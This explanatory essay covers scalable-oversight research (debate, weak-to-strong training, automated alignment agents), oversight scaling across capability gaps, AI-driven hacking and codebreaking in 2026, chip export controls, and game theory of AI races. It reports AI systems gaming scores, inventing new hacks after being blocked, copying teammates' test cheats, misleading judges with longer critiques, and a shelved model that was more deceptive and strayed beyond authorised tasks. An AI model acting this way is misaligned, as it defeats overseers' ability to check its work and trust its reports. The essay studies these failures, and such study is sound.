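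More recent work helps explain when debate is useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to code and logic problems and another criticise them. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique was as useful as a longer exchange. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But the second condition is worrying, because a judge far weaker than the critic may be unable to check any of the critic's claims.

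Debate took Carro and colleagues' human judges from worse than guessing to somewhat better than guessing, a real improvement but far from reliable oversight. A weighted vote across several people did better, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%. Debate was less dependable with AI judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

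Most of these experiments tested debate only between finished models, but debate is meant to be used in training, where a model has many thousands of attempts to discover what its judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solutions. The judge approved more and more solutions even as fewer of them were correct. When a copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

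The best accuracy was 72.6% for a model trained without debate, 74.7% for one trained with it, and 77.3% for one trained on correct answers. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training without debate and training on correct answers. If the gap is instead measured from the weak judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, which is closer to Burns and colleagues' measure, training recovered about 56% of it without debate and 76% with debate.

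The two-point improvement is small, but accuracy also did not collapse as training continued, which is the more useful result. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques, however, because the judge was biased towards length. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time. That was easy to notice, but if the critic had misled the judge only on the hardest problems, people without an answer key might have missed it.

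In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In a debate, both sides would have this skill. An overseer who relies on a single system's account of its own work lacks that protection, and Khan and colleagues' results with single advisers suggest that the overseer would do worse as the system became more persuasive.

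### AI agents as alignment researchers

Researchers have since used the weak-to-strong problem to test whether AI can do alignment research itself. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers had recovered 23%. The student model was about eight times the size of its teacher. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another promising method failed on coding.

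When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on a full-sized Claude model, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The team had not predicted these methods, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had similar agents work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and making up facts. For each fault, the agents looked for a way to retrain a small model to do better on public tests. They succeeded on all ten, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

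Twenty-eight experienced researchers also submitted ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so companies will be tempted to use agents for any work that can be judged by a score. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs it examined.

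Some researchers hope to extend this until AI does most of the work of aligning its successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. Developers first build agents that can run experiments, then confirm that the agents are not secretly pursuing their own aims. The agents then help align the next generation and gather evidence that it is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the new generation joins the work, and people gradually hand over more of it. The plan depends on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last.

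Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if every agent is trying to help. Chen's agents could test whether a method worked, but the only direct way to test whether a powerful new model would turn on people given the opportunity is to give it that opportunity. Someone must therefore judge what indirect evidence implies, and people may be consistently wrong about this without knowing it. Agents trained to win reviewers' approval would learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep making the ones they miss.

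Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times, but if they share the same blind spot, they will all miss it once in ten, and the company may believe its model is a hundred times safer than it is. Agents that share the same weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, even when each finding is sound.

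Human scientists also make mistakes, and whole fields have believed false theories for decades. Bowkis and colleagues answer that later experiments usually correct such errors, whereas people may discover a mistaken safety assessment only after a company has released a dangerous model. This matters less if people can recover from the release. With today's models they probably could, so the early stages of the plan are much less risky than the later ones.

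Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to train agents on work people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to work they can't check. The other is to break hard questions into parts that people can judge, as in debate. The weak-to-strong and debate experiments test these two ideas, and both give uneven results. Automating the research would still require a way to supervise systems stronger than their overseers.

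In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the system that does it would be the last alignment work people ever did. He thinks some automated research is better than none if companies go ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". His objection is weaker if people keep checking each generation of systems and can still follow the evidence.

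### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on frontier models. Each agent received programming problems on which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. An agent that broke its instructions in order to pass counted as cheating. In the first experiments, with an OpenAI model, the results were:

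| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with no work by teammates yet to see | 33% |
| Teammates' work visible, all of it honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat visible and marked as accepted | 94% |

Vaid found that the rise from 7% to 33% was caused by one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A developer who tested the agents only one at a time would have missed most of the problem.

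Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat showed them code that passed a test they couldn't pass honestly. Some may also have taken an accepted cheat as permission, but that can't explain why agents copied rejected ones.

Cheating could carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so starting again removed most of the effect. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of agents cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. On a second problem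 in these networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That shows the behaviour is avoidable, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a single faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use. They are good evidence that it can spread once it has started.

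### Incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents were involved in a hacking incident with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Conitzer notes that people disagree about how much responsibility for such incidents lies with the AI and how much with those who instruct it and choose where it operates. After several such incidents, he considers it undeniable that AI is a significant risk to computer security.

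Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

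Here the tests found a fault and the company accepted a delay because of it, which is how oversight should work. But the case is evidence only about faults that appear in tests, and a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave might show none.

### From small gaps to large ones

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other to maintain it. They rated the models' general ability on an Elo scale, on which a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven.

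They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do across such a gap, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one and every link having to hold. With the best number of links, their estimates were:

| Game | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

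The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally fell further as the gap grew.

Even with small steps, danger remains, because the chance of a failure grows with each link in the chain. If each link holds 90% of the time, a chain of five holds 59% of the time and a chain of ten 35%. Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for repeated attempts to control new systems. If each attempt carried a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven attempts.

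These are games in which the models were instructed to play the villain, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The differences between the games are more informative. As models became more capable overall, they improved faster at hiding flaws in code than at finding them. In debate, the judges improved while the debaters' success stayed roughly constant. Burns and colleagues found a similar split: larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less in chess. We therefore cannot predict from success with a small gap what will happen with a large one unless we also know the direction of the trend for that kind of task.

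Failures in small experiments are not conclusive either. AI debate did not help in 2023, partly because the debaters were weak, but it worked on much the same task a year later. However, Wen's agents and Kenton's critic found weaknesses in their scoring that people then had to correct, and more capable systems will probably find more.

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers could check the overseer against correct answers. People supervising a superintelligence would often have no such answers, and might not find out when their oversight had failed. Known incidents likewise include only the failures that somebody noticed. If systems become better at avoiding detection, the number of known incidents could fall while actual failures rise.

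## What history shows about computing superiority in war and trade

An AI system that stayed fully under its owner's control could still be dangerous to everyone else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder need not dominate anyone, as long as no rival could prevent it. Nobody can yet test whether superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage, but several countries have held, or seemed about to gain, a large lead in an earlier technology.

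### Codebreaking machines at Bletchley Park

In the Second World War, German forces enciphered their radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose settings they changed daily. Polish mathematicians had broken earlier versions and gave their methods to Britain and France in 1939. Turing then designed the bombe, an electromechanical machine. Codebreakers chose a phrase they suspected a message contained, such as a stock phrase from a weather report, and the bombe ran through the possible rotor positions and rejected every one that contradicted the guess. People then tested the few that were left.

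From early 1944, Bletchley Park also had Colossus, an electronic computer built by Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers. It read messages encrypted with the German High Command's Lorenz cipher from paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted statistical patterns that revealed the cipher's settings. Good worked with Turing on Enigma and later worked on the Lorenz cipher.

The decrypts helped the Allies steer convoys around submarines and, before the Normandy landings, showed them where most German divisions in the west were. Historians disagree about how much this shortened the war. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British intelligence, said in a 1993 lecture that it saved at least two years and probably four. He reasoned that without the decrypts the Allies would have lost more ships, taken longer to win in North Africa, and been unable to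 invade France until about 1946.

John Keegan, in *Intelligence in War* (2003), put much more weight on fighting strength than on intelligence. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete knew from decrypts when and how German paratroopers would attack, and still lost the island in under two weeks. Paul Kennedy's *Engineers of Victory* (2013) likewise gives much of the credit for winning the Battle of the Atlantic to escort ships, radar and long-range aircraft. The codebreaking advantage was also intermittent. In February 1942 the German navy added a rotor to its submarines' Enigma machines, which kept Bletchley from reading their messages for ten months, while German codebreakers were reading much of the Allied convoys' radio traffic.

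Hinsley's estimate that codebreaking shortened the war by four years is hard to accept, because it implies that the war in Europe would have lasted until 1949. The Soviet army was advancing on Germany with or without an invasion of France, and the United States had atomic bombs by the summer of 1945. Hinsley admitted that nobody could say what difference either would have made. The codebreakers clearly saved lives and time, but by telling the Allies where to send ships, aircraft and soldiers they already had.

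The advantage also depended on secrecy, since Germany could have changed its ciphers if it had known Britain was breaking them. Britain kept Colossus secret for decades after the war and broke up most of the machines. Britain had built one of the first electronic computers, but American companies came to dominate the computer industry.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The monopoly may have discouraged the Soviet Union from going further, but it did not make Stalin do what the United States wanted.

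One reason is that the arsenal was tiny. In a 1982 article, the historian David Alan Rosenberg counted two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. None was kept assembled, and assembling one took a team of 39 about two days. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

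American leaders also had little desire to start such a war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons, but the American government did not adopt the idea. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later. Its scientists were skilled, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them the American design.

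By Bostrom's definition, the United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in those years. It might have had one if it had kept its monopoly until it owned thousands of bombs and the means to deliver them. The case shows that a country with the first working weapon may still lack a usable supply, and may not know how long its lead will last.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

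Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project in 1982 to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Earlier generations had used valves, transistors and then increasingly dense chips to do arithmetic. The new machines would have many processors working in parallel to draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts and rules, and people would be able to talk to them in ordinary language.

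In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about the Japanese project. They argued that knowledge would become the new wealth of nations, and that whichever country led in machines that could reason with it would lead the world economy. This seemed plausible at a time when Japanese companies were already overtaking American ones in cars and memory chips. Feigenbaum was urging his government to invest in his own field, as he had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

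The United States responded quickly. Computer and chip companies formed a joint research company in Texas, and Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to make such cooperation easier. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on projects that included a self-driving military vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

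By 1992 Japan had spent about $400 million and built working parallel machines, some with hundreds of processors, but few people wanted them. Ordinary workstations had become so fast that special hardware for logic was hardly worth buying. Writing down an expert's knowledge as rules had proved slow, and the resulting systems were brittle. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. DARPA's programme produced some useful technology, but it too fell far short of machine intelligence.

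Feigenbaum and McCorduck correctly predicted that computing would become a main source of economic power, but they were wrong about which kind of computing would matter and which country would lead. American companies won through personal computers, software and the internet, none of which the Japanese plan was meant to produce. A reader who accepted the book's general argument in 1983 could not have told from it that the project would fail.

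### Why AI might be different

The bombe did only one step of a codebreaker's job, and an atomic bomb could not help design the next bomb. AI systems could do much of the work themselves, including research. A country with enough of them could add workers by making chips and robots, which takes far less time than raising and educating people.

AI could also widen a lead that began small. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would increase the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. Suppose one developer stays six months ahead of its rival. Its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if ability doubles every month.

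Economic growth works in a similar way. Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output and AI lets it grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. At first its output is one-third of everyone else's combined. To have 75% of the total it needs three times everyone else's, so the ratio must rise ninefold. Each year the ratio is multiplied by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.262, so the time required is

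t = ln 9 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 9.4 years

The country passes half of world output after about 4.7 years. By the end, its output has grown almost twelvefold and everyone else's by about a third. The balance of power has shifted heavily in its favor, even though nobody has become poorer.

The most fragile assumption is that the rest of the world stays at 3%. If other countries can buy or copy the technology, their growth will rise too:

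| Yearly growth in the rest of the world | Years until the leader has 75% of output |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.4 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 20% | 27 |
| 25% | 56 |

If the rest of the world also grows at 30%, the leader's share stops rising. No large economy has ever grown at close to that rate, and most economists do not expect even AGI to speed up growth much.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme case in which growth accelerates as an economy gets larger. In the paper's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, because more output pays for more AI workers, which produce more output. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls its conclusions speculative.

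Two separate blocs might start with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at first by 6% and 4% a year. If each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, the larger will have 86% of the total after fifteen years and 93% after sixteen. Its output would become infinite soon afterwards, so this growth cannot continue for long, but an initial lead does not have to be large to become overwhelming.

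If the United States produces 25% of world output and the countries producing the other 75% trade freely with one another, those countries together form the larger economy and grow faster. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have that much. The United States alone might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

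But no country makes everything it needs. The machines that print advanced chips come from ASML, a Dutch company, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. If a complete break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its economy then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in under two years. It could also threaten a break to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead.

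Forethought considers copying the strongest objection. OpenAI made systems similar to o1, an early reasoning model, easier to build just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing time. Rivals can train their own models on the output of any model a company sells access to, and they can take apart a robot or a chip. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would profit by teaching German workers to build better robots in German factories, but those robots would be in Germany.

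Stopping this would mean blocking many profitable sales. Forethought thinks a government might do so if a small group had seized power, or if a group of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the discussion site LessWrong objected that leaks would become rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets or be available to spy. On this view, even a small nation with a sufficient head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The objection is fair for secrets inside a laboratory, but it does not apply to products the leader must sell to grow.

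Members of a winning bloc would also have reason to worry about being left behind. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might keep the partners together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

A country might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would be very hard to catch. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

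A single company would find this harder. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines and had nine months before competitors matched its AI. Its physical capital would have to double every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world, since nine doublings give $512 trillion. Forethought earlier estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, though it later judged faster growth more plausible if AI first went through an intelligence explosion. The company would also need its government not to intervene while it became a military power.

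### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that first invents a technology often gains less than the one that uses it most widely. The book concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry but take decades to do so. They raise productivity across an economy only after many ordinary firms have changed how they work, so a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant laboratories.

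In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and had much of the best science, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding argues that this was because the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers across more of its economy, helped by its universities' early expansion of computer science. This difference in adoption matters more than the technical failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Even if the project had built excellent inference machines, most Japanese offices would still have needed people who could put them to work.

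Ding made a related argument in a 2023 article about China's "diffusion deficit." China scores well on measures of innovation, such as research spending and patents, but much worse on how widely its businesses adopt new technology. Anyone who looks only at its best laboratories will therefore overestimate its power.

The gap between the best AI laboratories is already short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than fourteen. They were still some months behind at the end of 2026. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A company in Brazil or Indonesia can therefore get a good model, and what it can do with the model depends much more on its staff, data and supply of chips. However, these comparisons cover only released models,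 and an American developer may have a better one that it has not released.

Ding's evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. A capable AI system could teach its users, rewrite a company's software and do the work of the engineers the company lacks. If so, diffusion could take years instead of decades, and a shortage of engineers would hold a country back less than it did Germany or Japan. But faster diffusion would also help the countries behind the leader, unless the leader kept its best systems to itself.

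### Hacking and codebreaking in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

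Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, access with up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By October it was offering its most capable models to security professionals through a programme with three levels of access.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs. On one of them, exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

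The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May 2026, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but they had also started spending much more on looking. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the new model's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

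If Chinese models are seven months behind the trend in hacking, as they have been in general ability, they would match Mythos Preview in mid-2027, about fourteen months after its release. That lead would be useful, but far shorter than the nuclear monopoly. Anthropic used it to help others fix security flaws, which a government that wanted to attack could have kept secret.

Later findings are closer to the codebreaking at Bletchley Park. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

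In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods used across the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing software bugs will not remove them. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both planned to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

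Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up the same move. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* noted that the agency did so after Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. But according to Anthropic, the government had been referring to the undisclosed weaknesses, which are unrelated to that attack.

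Outsiders don't know which algorithms are weak or how much work an attack takes, so they cannot tell whether this is a military advantage or mainly an expensive need to replace ciphers. A country that could read its rivals' messages would have something like the advantage the Allies had in 1944. It would probably not last, because every government now knows that it should change its ciphers, and two companies found weaknesses at about the same time, which suggests that others can too. But new ciphers cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

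### Chip export controls

The United States has tried since October 2022 to slow China's progress by restricting its access to advanced chips. It loosened the restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began reviewing sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States and a limit on sales to China of half the quantity shipped to American customers.

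Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing restricts imports to encourage its companies to use Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips and that Washington never approved sales of the generation in between.

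Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop them from getting around the controls this way, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

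These controls come closest to the deliberate blocking of diffusion that Forethought describes. They restrict chips, which are bulky and come from a few suppliers, but ideas and downloadable models can still spread. Nobody knows how far behind China's developers would be if they could buy every chip they wanted, so their lag of some months could mean that the controls work well or that they hardly matter. The rule could also do political damage. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the fragile improvement in relations between the two countries.

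### RAND's five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security problems a government would face from AGI. The first is the sudden arrival of a "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive strategic advantage, which might be a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate. The second, which is close to Ding's concern, is a slower shift in power as some countries use AI better than others throughout their economies and armed forces. The third is that AGI might help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, and the fourth is that it might act on its own in ways nobody controls. The fifth is instability, because countries may take dangerous risks out of fear that a rival will develop AGI first, whether or not the technology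 would deliver what they expect.

Mitre and Predd contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once physicists had split the atom, they could see a technical route to a weapon, and Albert Einstein could tell President Roosevelt in 1939 roughly what it would do. Nobody can describe AGI's military effects that precisely. Mitre and Predd argue that a government cannot safely ignore the possibility of a wonder weapon, though they do not claim that one is likely.

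A policy that helps with one of these problems can make another worse. Sharing AI widely makes it harder for any one country to dominate, but it also gives more capable tools to people who might build a biological weapon. Keeping the best systems secret reduces that danger, but rival governments then have to guess how far ahead the leader is. In 1949 the American government expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, even though it knew what kind of weapon it was looking for.

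## Game theory of rivals who build what both fear

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, argued that if superhuman machines are possible, someone will build them, even if every government understands the danger and is terrified of it. He thought advances in automation gave their owners such economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected safety rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

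In game theory terms, Vinge was claiming that building is a dominant strategy, meaning that each rival does better by building, no matter what the others do. Whether that is true depends on how the builder's gain compares with the harm it suffers, and Vinge did not quantify either.

### Conitzer's game

Conitzer worked out how dangerous the technology would have to be for Vinge's claim to fail. Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives that player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players. The damage can exceed 1, since a 15% chance of a disaster ten times as bad as success is good makes r equal to 1.5.

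Suppose the risks add up, so that two builders do twice the damage of one. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by building and loses r, so building is dominant when r is below 1. But A also suffers from B's decision. If both build, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is negative once r is above ½. When r is between ½ and 1, both players therefore build and both regret the result. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With r at ¾, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

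| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −½, −½ | ¼, −¾ |
| A does not build | −¾, ¼ | 0, 0 |

Vinge's claim holds in this range because fear of the outcome stops neither player. It fails when r is above 1, because a player then loses more than it gains by building, so each refrains no matter what its rival does.

Risks might not add up, however. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second builder would then add no danger. With r at 3/2, the payoffs become:

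| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −½, −½ | −½, −3/2 |
| A does not build | −3/2, −½ | 0, 0 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does. If B holds off, building would leave A worse off by ½. If B builds, A faces the danger either way, so it does better to build and get the benefit. "Nobody builds" and "everybody builds" are both equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

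Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but a single candle could burn down the whole building. Neither would light one if the other didn't, but if one is going to, the other gains little by sitting in the dark. Conitzer thinks people would most likely end up in this position through habit, because they had always lit small candles safely and kept lighting them when only large ones were on sale.

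He suspects the real situation falls between the two tables. If a second builder adds half as much damage as the first, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ⅔ and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, neither player builds.

The remedy depends on which game the rivals are in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who is certain that its rival will hold off still gains ¼ by building, so an agreement works only if breaking it brings a penalty larger than ¼. In the Stag Hunt, a player with that certainty does best by holding off too, so the players need assurance about each other but no threat of a penalty.

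They don't need complete assurance either. If A thinks B will hold off with probability p, A loses an average of (1 − p) × r by holding off and r − 1 by building, so holding off is better when p is above 1/r. If r is 3/2, A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold off, but if r is 10, it only has to be more than 10% sure. Contrary to Vinge, enough fear does stop people from building in this game.

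Some of the people involved talk as if they were in a Stag Hunt. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and said he thought so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. These promises were easy to make, since neither man expected to have to keep them soon.

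### Racing to the Precipice

Players in Conitzer's game either build or hold off. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead assumes that every team builds, and models how much safety each would give up to be first.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

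If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that figure is higher than 1. More teams means less safety because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by gambling. With e at 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
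| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

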